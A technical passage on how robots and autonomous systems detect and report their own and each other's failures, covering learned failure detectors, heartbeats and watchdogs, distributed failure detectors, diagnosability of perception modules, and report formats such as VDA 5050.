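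Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as fitting a square nut onto a peg, and on two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for example by shifting the camera 10 centimetres mid-run or crumpling the towel. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The best results averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. For example, a monitor that caught 72 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 20 per cent of successful runs would score 76 per cent. These averages use the best result in each setting, so a designer who has to pick one failure score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

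The main competing method in these tests was STAC, which samples 256 possible movements at each step and checks whether successive plans agree. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, while logpZO took about 0.04. In nearly all the simulated settings it was also the slowest to raise an alarm, and on average its alarm came after a successful run would have finished.

These detectors tend to mistake unfamiliar conditions for failure. One policy trained with white and grey towels still cleaned up the spill in 76 per cent of runs when given a green one. But with thresholds set under familiar conditions, most detectors did worse in the changed real-robot tasks, and some marked nearly every run as a failure. Xu and colleagues argue that many of the successful runs were slow and jittery, and perhaps should count as failures. That is partly fair, but an operator who only needed the spill wiped up would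 probably still count them as successes. Setting new thresholds in each new environment helps, but it requires successful runs there, which a robot doesn't have on its first visit.

### Predicting a policy's failures

If developers have examples of failure, they can train a second network to predict it. At each step, *SAFE* feeds the numbers from the policy's last internal layer to a network with only one or two layers. In one version, this network outputs a value between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the running total. Training pushes the total up for runs that failed and down for runs that succeeded, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond per step.

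The hope is that a model's internal state looks similar during failures, whatever the task. The experiments covered three vision-language-action models in simulation and one on a real arm. The real arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. In each experiment, some tasks were left out of the training data. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for the detector and some competing methods.

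| Method | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token-confidence score | 56 | 62 | 59 | 54 |
| logpZO, adapted to the policy's internal numbers | 80 | 71 | 64 | 52 |
| Best measure of distance from past runs | 81 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| *SAFE*, running-total version | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |

(The token scores for simulation cover only the two models that produce tokens.)

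The fall from 87 to 64 on the real robot is the most important result. A detector that works well on tasks it has seen is useful in a factory that repeats them, but a general-purpose robot gets new instructions all the time. On three of the five combinations of model and test, the detector also raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than its threshold should have allowed, because the new tasks didn't resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

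A warning is also more useful if it comes early, but researchers disagree about how early the *SAFE* detector can give one. *SAFE* reports that, for one model in simulation, the detector flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. The robot has barely moved at that point, so the detector must be responding to something other than a mistake, such as a hard starting position or instruction. *ActProbe* (2026), which describes a competing detector, says that *SAFE* cannot detect a failure until it happens. Its detector uses only the policy's planned movements, measuring their size and how well each new batch agrees with the previous one. *ActProbe* reports a 9 per cent lead in early detection on unseen tasks. Both claims come from researchers promoting their own detectors, and both may be true, but of different policies.

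"Detection time" has more than one definition. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages it over only the failures that a monitor catches, while *SAFE* includes missed failures and counts them as detected at the end of the run. If a monitor catches two failures out of ten, each a tenth of the way through the run, its average detection time is 10 per cent of the run by the first definition and 82 per cent by the second.

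Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues offer a more independent check, since they evaluated monitors without proposing one of their own. They found that a score that merely counted steps separated successful runs from failed ones perfectly, because their simulator ended each run as soon as the robot succeeded, while every failed run lasted the full 220 steps. One monitor, which counted the steps since the arm's last appreciable movement, scored 98 on whole runs but 64 when the comparison used only an early part of each run. *SAFE* had anticipated this problem in the same family of tests and compared runs at equal length.

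That monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It caught 88 per cent of one policy's failures, and its alarms came at step 133 on average. It raised false alarms in 7 per cent of successful runs, while a detector modelled on *SAFE* and set for the same 5 per cent had a false-alarm rate of 26.5 per cent.

To find out whether the alarms came in time, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted the robot from saved moments in the same policy's 66 failed runs. Only 14 runs contained a moment from which carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success, and the last such moment typically came at step 44. With a simple scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go and backed off before trying again, 33 runs could still be saved at some point, typically until step 64. An alarm at step 133 would usually be too late for either approach. Poor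 monitoring only partly explains this, because in similar tests an alarm at a random time was also too late in about 73 per cent of the failures that could have been saved. Many of these runs went wrong so early that a monitor would need to predict the failure.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to predict what the robot's next action will lead to and estimate the risk before the robot carries it out. Designers can also combine detectors, as in Sentinel, which is described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Sentinel uses STAC's comparison of successive plans to catch erratic movements, and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to catch a policy that moves steadily but makes no progress. The combination covers more kinds of failure, but if each detector raises false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, as many as 10 per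 cent of those runs could be disrupted by a false alarm.

### Why self-checks have a ceiling

A module that checks itself usually uses the same processor, memory and power supply for the check as for the work it is checking, so one fault can disable both. Suppose the localisation module stores its half-metre limit on position jumps as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. If the exponent's highest bit flips from 0 to 1, the limit becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ metres. The check still runs ten times a second, but it will never raise another alarm because no position jump could exceed that limit.

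Hardware faults can also corrupt a result without stopping the program or raising an exception, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Suppose the robot stores a position of 12 metres as 1,200 centimetres. The plausibility check would detect a flip in the bit worth 1,024, which changes the position to 176, but would miss a flip in the bit worth 16, because the change to 1,184 is well within the limit. Repeating the calculation and comparing the answers would reveal an error caused by a temporary disturbance, but a processor with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice.

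Learned detectors share internal data as well as hardware with the module they check. SAFE uses the policy's internal features, and FAIL-Detect uses image features from the policy's vision network. If that network turns a fogged image into the same features as a clear view of an empty corridor, the policy will keep driving and the detector will find nothing unusual. A separate camera might reveal the error, but that evidence would come from outside the module. A module that has stopped can't check itself, so other modules have to detect the failure, for instance when its heartbeat, a message it should send at fixed intervals, doesn't arrive.

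## How can other components detect a failure that nobody reports?

Other modules can detect a crash because the crashed module's messages stop arriving. If a module keeps running but sends wrong data, its messages still arrive, so the others need their own evidence of what the data should look like.

### Watchdogs, heartbeats and pings

A **watchdog timer** is a counter, usually in its own circuit, that restarts a processor when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting it before that happens. Suppose the inspection robot's motor controller runs a cycle every 10 milliseconds and resets a 50-millisecond watchdog at the end of each one. If the program gets stuck in an endless loop, the resets stop and the processor restarts within 50 milliseconds. The main program has to send the resets itself, because a separate timer routine may keep sending them while the main program hangs.

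**Heartbeats** apply the same idea across a network. A monitor raises an alarm when too many heartbeats fail to arrive. In a **ping-echo** check, the monitor sends a request and waits for a reply. This takes two messages instead of one but lets the monitor check a module just before relying on it.

*A Case Study on Formal Verification of Self-Adaptive Behaviors* (Iftikhar and Weyns, 2012) describes ping-echo checks between traffic cameras along a road. When a traffic jam spans the view of several cameras, they form a group with one leader, which reports the jam. Each camera pings the cameras it depends on. If the leader stops replying, the others choose a new leader and carry on without a view of the failed camera's stretch of road.

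Iftikhar and Weyns checked this design with Uppaal, a program that explores the states a model can reach. Ruling out a deadlock, in which the cameras all wait for each other's replies, took 7 seconds for 6 cameras and about 22 minutes for 60. The design passed every check, but the checks covered only failures scripted in advance, because allowing failures at arbitrary moments produced too many states to explore.

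A monitor can also restart a component that has gone silent. Naik, Parashar and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learned Developing an Assembly System for WRS 2020 Assembly Challenge*, built a two-armed robot with a watchdog program that listened for heartbeats from the arms, grippers and cameras, searched a log file for communication errors, and restarted any part that failed. The program that carried out the task ran separately, so it survived these restarts and could resume where it had stopped. With the watchdog, the robot ran for close to three hours without human intervention on several occasions, compared with an average of 7 minutes and 12 seconds before a person had to intervene without it.

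That is a large improvement from a mechanism that works without identifying why a component failed. However, the test left out inserting parts, which the robot couldn't yet do reliably. Naik and colleagues took months to discover that a nearby Wi-Fi access point was disturbing the force sensors in the robot's arms. A heartbeat would not have revealed this, because a sensor can send noisy readings on time.

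The monitor can fail too. In *A Health-Check Model for Autonomic Systems Based on a Pulse Monitor*, Sterritt and Bustard (2004) recommend that at least two other parts monitor each part of a system. For example, the users' computers in an office network could form a ring in which each monitors its left and right neighbours.

### How long should a monitor wait?

Suppose a driverless car's laser module sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, and a monitor raises an alarm after three missed heartbeats in a row. If the module crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the alarm comes 300 milliseconds later. If it crashes just before the next one is due, the alarm comes after 200 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 3 to 4.5 metres before the alarm.

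The network may also lose heartbeats from a module that is working. If it loses 1 per cent of them independently, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten heartbeats a second, that produces a false alarm about every 28 hours. The table shows what happens with other limits.

| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Time from crash to alarm | Longest distance travelled | Average time to a false alarm |
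|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100 ms | 1.5 m | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 100–200 ms | 3 m | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 200–300 ms | 4.5 m | 28 hours |
| 4 | 300–400 ms | 6 m | 117 days |

Allowing one more missed heartbeat makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer, but the car travels another 1.5 metres before a failure is detected. Reducing false alarms matters more in a system with many modules. If the car monitors 20 of them with a limit of three missed heartbeats, it will have a false alarm about every 84 minutes.

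Sending heartbeats more often can both speed up detection and make false alarms rarer. With a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds and a limit of four missed heartbeats, the alarm comes within 200 milliseconds of a crash, and a false alarm comes about every 58 days. However, this doubles the number of messages, which can itself cause delays and losses on a crowded network.

These false-alarm figures are too low for networks that lose messages in bursts, as real networks often do. If interference blocks the network for half a second once an hour, about five heartbeats in a row disappear, and every limit in the table produces an hourly false alarm. Raising the limit to six would prevent these alarms, but the car could then travel 9 metres before the monitor detected a real failure.

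The best limit therefore depends on what the system does after an alarm. Restarting a gripper needlessly may waste a few seconds, but a car that stops needlessly on a motorway can cause a crash. Detection can take only part of the available reaction time, because the car must also choose a response and carry it out.

### A slow module looks like a dead one

Sterritt and Bustard call a part of a system "dead" when it is not communicating. Their example is a file server that nobody can contact because its software has crashed, its machine has failed or it has lost its network connection. An overloaded server also looks dead until its late reply arrives.

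If engineers know the longest possible delay, they can set the timeout just above it, and silence then proves that the module or its connection has failed. If delays have no upper bound, no timeout can give that proof. Suppose a monitor waits *T* seconds before it declares a module dead, and compare two cases:

- The module has crashed, so no message arrives.
- The module is working, but its next message takes longer than *T* seconds.

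Up to time *T*, the monitor has received the same messages whether the module has crashed or its messages are only delayed, so it must reach the same conclusion in both cases. If it declares the module dead, it is wrong when the messages are only delayed, and if it never does, it misses the crash. A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem, because a message can always take longer than the timeout.

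Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out what a system can still achieve with a detector that makes mistakes. They describe such a detector by two properties:

- **Completeness** means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed module and never stops suspecting it.
- **Accuracy** limits how often the detector suspects modules that are working.

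Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every module or accurate by suspecting none. Both properties come in several strengths. The strictest form of accuracy forbids suspecting any module before it crashes. A much weaker form requires only that, from some unknown moment onwards, at least one working module is not suspected by any working module.

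Chandra and Toueg applied this to **consensus**, in which all working modules must settle on the same value, such as which camera should lead a group. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus if delays have no bound and even one module may crash. Chandra and Toueg proved that completeness and the weaker form of accuracy are enough for consensus if more than half of the modules keep working. They assume that messages between working modules eventually arrive and that modules fail only by crashing.

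Their method works in rounds, and a different module coordinates each one. With five modules, a round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator collects the current choices of at least three modules, counting itself.
2. It proposes the choice that a module accepted most recently.
3. Each module accepts the proposal or, if its detector suspects the coordinator, refuses and moves on to the next round.
4. If three modules accept, the choice is final.

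Any two groups of three modules out of five share at least one member, so once three modules have accepted camera 4 as leader, every later coordinator will learn of that choice and propose it again. A false suspicion can waste a round, but it can't lead to two different leaders. Completeness ensures that no module waits forever for a crashed coordinator. Accuracy ensures that a coordinator that no module suspects eventually gets its turn, and its round succeeds.

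A heartbeat monitor can approximate such a detector by lengthening its timeout whenever a suspected module turns out to be working. If delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will grow past it and the false suspicions will stop. This is good enough for choosing a leader among traffic cameras, but much less useful for a car approaching a junction, because the theorem only guarantees a decision eventually and sets no deadline.

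### Modules that test each other

If a module sends its data on time but the data are wrong, other modules can detect the failure by comparing its output with their own. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong but doesn't show which. Preparata, Metze and Chien modelled this problem in the late 1960s for computers with several processors. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) extends that model to the modules that a driverless car uses to interpret its surroundings.

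In the original model, each processor tests some of the others and passes or fails each one. A working processor always gives the right verdict, while a faulty one may give either verdict. A system is ***t*-diagnosable** if the test results reveal exactly which processors are faulty whenever no more than *t* are. This requires at least two conditions.

**If up to *t* modules may be faulty, there must be at least 2*t* + 1 modules.** Suppose there are only four and two may be faulty. Modules A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. Faulty modules can give any verdict, so either pair could be the faulty one. A system of 2*t* modules or fewer can always be split into two groups of at most *t* that can produce such a tie.

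**Each module must have at least *t* testers.** Suppose a module has only *t* − 1 testers and all of them are faulty. Their verdicts are unreliable, and because up to *t* modules can be faulty, the module itself may be working or faulty. Its own verdicts on other modules can't show which, because a faulty module can happen to give correct verdicts.

A ring of five modules, in which each tests the next, shows the difference between these conditions. Five modules are enough for *t* = 2, but each has only one tester, so the ring can't be more than 1-diagnosable. Suppose module 5 reports that module 1 is faulty and every other test is a pass. If there is only one fault, it must be in module 5 or module 1. Module 4 is therefore working, and it passed module 5, so the fault is in module 1. If two faults are possible, module 2 may be faulty as well, because its only tester is module 1.

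Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full theorem adds a third. In a system of *n* modules, for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, every group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules must test more than *p* modules outside the group. This rules out small clusters that the rest of the system can't check.

Antonante and colleagues found such a cluster in their own example, an eleven-module system that works out a car's position. Eleven modules would allow up to five simultaneous faults to be identified, and at least two testers for every module would allow up to two. But the system is only 1-diagnosable, meaning that a faulty module is guaranteed to be identifiable only if it is the only one. One module processes satellite positioning data, and another compares laser scans with a detailed map. These two test each other, and their only other tester is the module that fuses all the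 position estimates. If the fusion module is faulty and the other two disagree, no other module can show which of the two is wrong.

Another test from outside the cluster could break this tie. For example, Antonante and colleagues suggest that the module that reads the map could reject a satellite position that puts the car in water. Perception modules need such checks because, unlike the processors in the original model, they produce different kinds of output. A module that estimates motion from images can report that an image is too dark to use, and one that receives data from three motion sensors can identify the sensor whose readings don't match the other two.

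### Comparing modules over time

A system can also test a module's output against its own recent output, because a car can't jump from one place to another or brake harder than its brakes allow. Antonante and colleagues represent this by making a copy of the system for each moment and adding tests between the copies. In their example, the group of modules that produce data 100 times a second is 1-diagnosable at any single moment, while three copies of the group, covering 0.02 seconds, are 3-diagnosable together.

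This improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the larger system counts a module's failure at each moment as a separate fault. A module that stays broken for all three moments counts as three faults, the whole allowance. The tests over time help most with brief faults. If several modules fail at once but were right just before and after, comparisons with those moments can expose them.

The model also assumes that a working module's tests are always right. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, drop this assumption. They tested the approach on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator where they knew the true position of every obstacle.

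Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, laser and radar, and a fourth module fuses the results. The researchers compared every pair of these four outputs for three kinds of mistake: a missing or imaginary obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong label, such as a car labelled as a pedestrian. They ran the resulting 18 tests every 0.3 seconds in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck.

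They then compared several ways to infer faults from the test results. The most sophisticated, a *factor graph*, learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most probable combination of faults. Another method looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. Two simple rules served as baselines. When two outputs disagree, one rule marks both as faulty, and the other marks only the one ranked lower on a fixed list of reliability, with radar at the top and the camera at the bottom.

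| Method | Correct verdicts on individual faults | Correct verdicts on which modules are faulty | Correct verdicts on whether there is any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Mark both as faulty | 84.9% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

(The first column covers faults in modules and in their outputs. For outputs alone, the factor graph reached 96.7 per cent, which the paper's text mistakenly gives as its overall accuracy.)

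The factor graph's lead over the reliability ranking is small, at 24 verdicts out of 2,640 (165 test samples with 16 possible faults each). The ranking was better at identifying faulty modules, and every other method in the table was better than the factor graph at detecting that something was wrong. The factor graph can treat a failed test as a false alarm, so it marks fewer working parts as faulty but also misses some real faults. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detecting a fault and the factor graph for identifying it.

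A system can diagnose faults with high accuracy and still miss many of them, because accuracy also counts every correct verdict that a part is working. The factor graph caught about 67 per cent of faults, and about 85 per cent of the faults it reported were real. Adding tests between consecutive moments raised its overall accuracy only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. Speed was not a problem, since each diagnosis took less than 4 milliseconds.

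The experiments also show that the theoretical guarantees depend heavily on the quality of the tests. If a test always fails when anything it covers is wrong, the Apollo system is 5-diagnosable. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, as when two detectors miss the same obstacle, the system is only 3-diagnosable. If a test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong, the system is 0-diagnosable. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, but a designer who can't rule out such misses has no guarantee of identifying even one fault.

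In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor identified the camera's mistake 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed before impact, the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. Over ten further runs in different light and weather, the warning came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one type of accident, and the monitor had no control over the brakes.

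The alarm also stopped briefly as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the laser detector missed it. Their outputs agreed, so the tests passed. The researchers suggest that a better test would take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish just because it has left a sensor's view.

### Teams that check whether they share a plan

A team can fail when its members follow different plans, even if each member is working as designed. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied this in a battlefield simulation in which software agents piloted helicopters. In one run, a scout and two attackers were supposed to fly to a point where the attackers would land while the scout flew ahead. One attacker landed, but the other's sensor failed to detect the point, so it flew on with the scout. In another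 run, an attacker missed a radio message telling it to join the scout and stayed on the ground indefinitely.

Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar failures, none of which the agents had detected. Each agent took the lack of messages to mean that the others were following the same plan. People watching the simulation usually noticed the problem quickly, because they could see one helicopter land while another flew on. Constant radio reports would not have been a good solution, because the agents were in hostile territory and sometimes the radio itself had failed.

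The researchers therefore had agents infer each other's plans from their movements and compare those plans with their own. The comparison can also reveal why the agents disagree. If an attacker is still flying when its partner lands, it can infer that the partner has detected the landing point. This conflicts with its own record, in which nobody has reached that point yet, so it can correct the record and land, or ask its partner which of them is right.

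But some movements fit more than one plan. The scout flies forward whether it is still on the way to the landing point or has passed it, so an attacker can't tell which plan the scout is following. Kaminka and Tambe tested two rules for such cases on all eight combinations of agents that might miss the landing point. In six of these combinations, the agents ended up with different plans.

| Monitoring agent and rule | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
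|---|---|---|
| One attacker, assumes agreement where possible | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker, assumes disagreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| The scout, assumes agreement where possible | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

Kaminka and Tambe proved that the attacker's difficulty is general. If the same movements fit both agreement and disagreement, a single monitor that looks only for the most or only for the least agreement must give the same answer in both cases. The argument about slow and dead modules has the same form. An attacker could look for both the most and the least agreement and use the radio only when the two answers differ, as they did in four of the eight cases.

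The scout did better because it could always tell when an attacker's plan differed from its own. An attacker flies under one plan and lands under the other. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a *key agent* for two plans if its visible behaviour differs between them.

Their main result follows from this. If every pair of plans has at least one key agent, and each team member monitors the key agents and assumes agreement where possible, then whenever there is a disagreement, at least one member will detect it, and nobody will raise a false alarm. The members don't need to monitor everyone, exchange constant messages or even identify each other's plans correctly. In one case, the scout inferred the wrong plan for both attackers but still detected the disagreement, because neither possible plan matched its own.

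The guarantee holds only if the true plan is always among those that a monitor considers possible and the whole team is meant to follow the same plan. Each of the three helicopters was a key agent for some pair of plans, so no helicopter could ignore another. The saving would be greater in a larger team if many of its members behaved the same way under every plan.

Comparing plans also can't detect a mistake that the whole team shares. In one of the eight combinations, all three helicopters missed the landing point and flew on together, so their plans still matched.

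## What should a failure report say, and who should receive it?

After detecting a failure, a monitor has to send a report that its recipients can act on. If the inspection robot loses its position, the planner needs a list of routes to discard, the operator needs to know whether the robot can drive back by itself, and a technician needs to know which part to examine.

### A bad report and a good one

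Suppose workers have stacked crates along a corridor, and at 14:32:05 the robot's laser scans stop matching its map. The localisation module collects more scans and detects at 14:32:10 that its position estimate is wrong.

"Error 17: navigation problem" is a bad report because it doesn't distinguish a lost position from a jammed wheel. The planner can only stop everything, and the operator has to find somebody who knows what 17 means. A good report would contain the following.

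| Question | Answer in the good report | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which module? | Localisation, robot 3 | To find the modules that use its output |
| Which function is lost? | Position on the map; the speed estimate still works | To avoid giving up functions that still work |
| Since when? | Last good match 14:32:05, failure detected 14:32:10 | To find decisions that relied on bad data |
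| How certain? | Very likely: 30% of laser points match the map, down from 85%, in 50 scans in a row | To choose between slowing down and stopping |
| Can recent outputs be trusted? | Not after 14:32:05 | To discard the wrong positions |
| What remains possible? | Stopping, detecting obstacles, driving slowly under remote control | To choose a fallback |

Both times matter because the robot kept working between them. At 1 metre per second, it drove up to five metres while its position estimate was wrong. The planner may have computed a route from the wrong place, and the camera module may have filed a photo of gauge 6 as gauge 7. If the report gave only the time of detection, both mistakes could stay in the robot's records. The reporting module may be unable to determine exactly when the failure began, so it should give the last time there was good evidence that its output was right.

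Common formats cover only part of this list. ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, has a standard status message with a severity level, a component name, a description, a hardware identifier and a list of named values. The message has no dedicated field for certainty or for what still works. Developers can add these to the named values, but a planner can use them only if its programmers know which names to look for.

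VDA 5050 is an interface that lets one control system direct mobile robots from different manufacturers. The latest version, from Germany's automotive industry association (VDA, 2026), defines error levels partly by what the robot can still do.

| Level | Example | Can it continue its current order? | Can it take a new order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dirty laser scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent | Low battery | Yes | Yes |
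| Critical | The object to pick up isn't there | No | Yes |
| Fatal | Lost position | No | No |

The control system can decide from the level alone whether to do nothing, give the robot another job or send a person. But the four levels give little detail. A robot that has lost its position is classed as "fatal" even if it could still move slowly to the side of the corridor under remote control. VDA 5050 therefore also has fields for the order or action that caused the error and for a readable hint about how to fix it, which the robot can supply in several languages.

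### Status, data and silence

A report about data should have a separate field or channel from the data itself, so that no recipient can mistake one for the other, as Ariane 5's main computer did. A common error is to send the position (0, 0) to mean "unknown". That is also a real place on the map, so a planner may compute a route from it. VDA 5050 instead puts a true-or-false field called "localized" next to the coordinates. When this field is false, the recipient must not trust the coordinates and the robot must not resume automatic driving.

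The robot can also send a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its position estimate, but VDA restricts this score to logging and display. Each robot therefore decides when its estimate has become too poor to use. This makes sense in a mixed fleet, where 0.6 from one manufacturer may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, but it prevents the control system from responding gradually, for example by leaving more space around a robot whose position is slightly uncertain.

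"None" and "unknown" also need different codes. In VDA 5050, an empty list of loads means that the robot is carrying nothing, and a robot that can't tell whether it has a load must leave the list out. The error list doesn't make this distinction. If it is empty, the robot has no active errors, but a robot whose monitors had all stopped working might also send an empty list.

Recipients also have to treat silence as a possible failure, and ROS has a status level called "stale" for this purpose. In an online forum, the developers dornhege and jbohren (2012) discussed how the program that collects the reports adds this status, rather than the silent program itself.

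VDA 5050 has a similar arrangement for whole robots. When a robot connects to the server that relays its messages, it leaves a "last will", a message that its connection has broken. The server publishes this message if the robot's heartbeats stop. The timestamp dates from when the robot connected, perhaps hours earlier, so the recipient has to note the time of arrival instead.

A report can also get lost. VDA 5050 robots repeat their full list of active errors in every status message, at least every 30 seconds, so the next message makes up for a lost one. That is enough for a robot that has already stopped itself. If another machine has to brake within a second, the sender should repeat the report until the recipient acknowledges it, and should switch to a safe action of its own if no acknowledgement arrives. Under VDA 5050, a robot that asks to enter a restricted zone and receives no answer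 in time must act as if it had been refused, so a lost message causes a delay instead of a collision.

People may need to reply to a failure report twice. The OPC Foundation's *11.3.6 Persistent Error*, part of a standard for machine-vision systems, distinguishes acknowledgement (somebody has seen the message) from confirmation (somebody has dealt with the problem). Both are mandatory when a person has to do something physical before work can continue, optional for warnings, and unnecessary for purely informative messages.

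### One fault, many alarms

If the robot's laser scanner breaks, the localisation module loses its position, the obstacle detector receives no data and the planner can't compute a route. The operator sees four alarms, although only the scanner needs repair. A **dependency graph** records which modules use the output of which others, and software can use it to find the source:

1. Mark every module that reports an error.
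2. For each marked module, check whether anything it depends on is marked as well.
3. If so, treat its alarm as a consequence. If not, treat the module as a probable source.

The automated shuttles described earlier use such a graph. In the *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, the diagnoses for each subsystem form a group with one of five states: OK, warning, error, ignore or unknown. "Ignore" means the group's alarms are currently irrelevant, usually because something the group depends on has failed.

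| Induced failure | Dependency analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Off | Errors in several groups, including some not directly linked to the sensor |
| Sensor | On | Error in the sensor group; localisation and perception ignored after a brief localisation error |
| Localisation | On | Error in localisation; perception ignored; sensors unaffected |

The researchers also tested whether the system took account of what the shuttle was doing. A missing plan produced an error while the shuttle was driving but not while it waited at a stop, where it needed no plan.

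The brief localisation error in the second test shows that the first alarm doesn't always identify the source of a failure. The sensor check counted messages over a period, so it detected the missing data only after the localisation check had raised its alarm. A rule that traced the failure to the earliest alarm would have sent the technician to the wrong subsystem.

The shuttles respond to errors before diagnosing them. If a component essential for manoeuvring has an error, the shuttle immediately slows by 1 metre per second every second. From 5 metres per second, it would stop after 5 seconds and 12.5 metres. For less critical errors, it plans a stop that takes obstacles into account. In either case, it saves up to 30 seconds of earlier data for investigation.

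Ignoring dependent alarms can hide a second fault. If a sensor and the localisation software fail independently, the display shows only the sensor error, and the software fault may go unnoticed until someone has replaced the sensor. A dependency graph also points to the wrong module if the real source raises no alarm.

Dubey, Karsai and Mahadevan, in *Fault-Adaptivity in Hard Real-Time Component-Based Software Systems*, use a **timed failure propagation graph** to handle faults whose source raises no alarm. The graph links possible faults to their effects, including effects that nobody monitors, and can include how long each effect takes to spread. In their example from aircraft software, a sensor should send data every four seconds to a positioning component, which supplies a display. A bug stops the sensor from sending anything, but no monitor in the sensor checks for this. The only alarm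 comes from the positioning component, because its data is too old.

The three-step rule would identify the positioning component as faulty, because nothing it depends on has reported an error. But the propagation graph contains a path from a bug in the sensor, through missing data, to old data in the positioning component. It also contains a path from another sensor fault, in which one part of the program prevents another from running. Both paths start in the sensor, so the software can identify the sensor as the faulty component without determining which fault it has.

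For each possible explanation, the software lists the alarms that support it, those that contradict it, those that should have appeared but haven't, and those it expects next. Including these lists in a report would help a technician see what evidence would change the diagnosis. However, the framework acts only on explanations that fit the evidence perfectly. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that real monitors can be missing or unreliable, and they leave less certain diagnoses to future work.

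### Passing a problem up

A failure report should go first to the modules that use the failed module's output, because they may act on bad data within milliseconds. It should also go to the layer above if that layer can try something else. People need the report only if they have something to do or decide.

In the aircraft example, the positioning component has a local manager that responds to old data by reusing the previous value. This keeps the display working but doesn't repair the sensor, so the local manager reports both the alarm and its own response to a system-level manager, which can restart the sensor. The report should include the response because the next component may receive bad data if the local manager ignores an error, or no data at all if it aborts the operation. The inspection robot's report should likewise include the fact that the localisation module has already restarted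 its map matching once, without success.

*A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a robot with three layers similar to Gat's. When a layer finishes a command, it returns a result ⟨*s*, Δ⟩, in which *s* is success or failure and Δ contains possible explanations for a failure. The middle layer can retry a failed action a limited number of times before passing the problem up.

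The upper layer needs these details because an action that fails may still have changed something. To pass through a closed door, the robot checks the door, opens it, drives through and closes it. If the robot gets stuck while driving through, the door is left open. A planner that receives only "failed" may still have the door recorded as closed and plan to open it again.

Even a report of success can be wrong. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot whose limited sensing doesn't detect that it has dropped a part while loading a machine. The planning layer can discover the mistake when the machine's next step fails. It then searches for a history that fits the robot's observations, by replacing a recorded action with a failed version (the robot dropped the part) or adding an outside event (somebody removed it). The search takes a lot of computation and can find only faults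 and events modelled in advance.

In a robot competition based on factory logistics, a prototype by Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues always gave the robots some way to recover. But the team had not fully integrated diagnosis across the layers. The robots were often uncertain about their true situation, so they needed drastic recovery strategies that may have thrown away useful progress.

The top layer may be outside the robot. If a VDA 5050 robot can't reach a point in its order, it must report this, stop trying and wait for instructions. The control system can then send a different robot, an option the first robot can't evaluate.

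### Reports to people

A remote technician needs enough evidence to tell which repair is needed. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes hospital transport robots with two monitors for their laser scanners. One checks whether the robot's operating system recognises the scanner, and the other checks whether the scanner's software is sending data. If the first check fails, the technician might suspect a cable or the power supply. If only the second fails, the software is a better place to start.

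People without technical training need an explanation in ordinary language. Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues built a system that generates such explanations from the robot's record of what went wrong (*Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*). It distinguishes four cases: the robot doesn't know the action, the person isn't authorised to request it, a necessary condition is false, or the action fails during execution.

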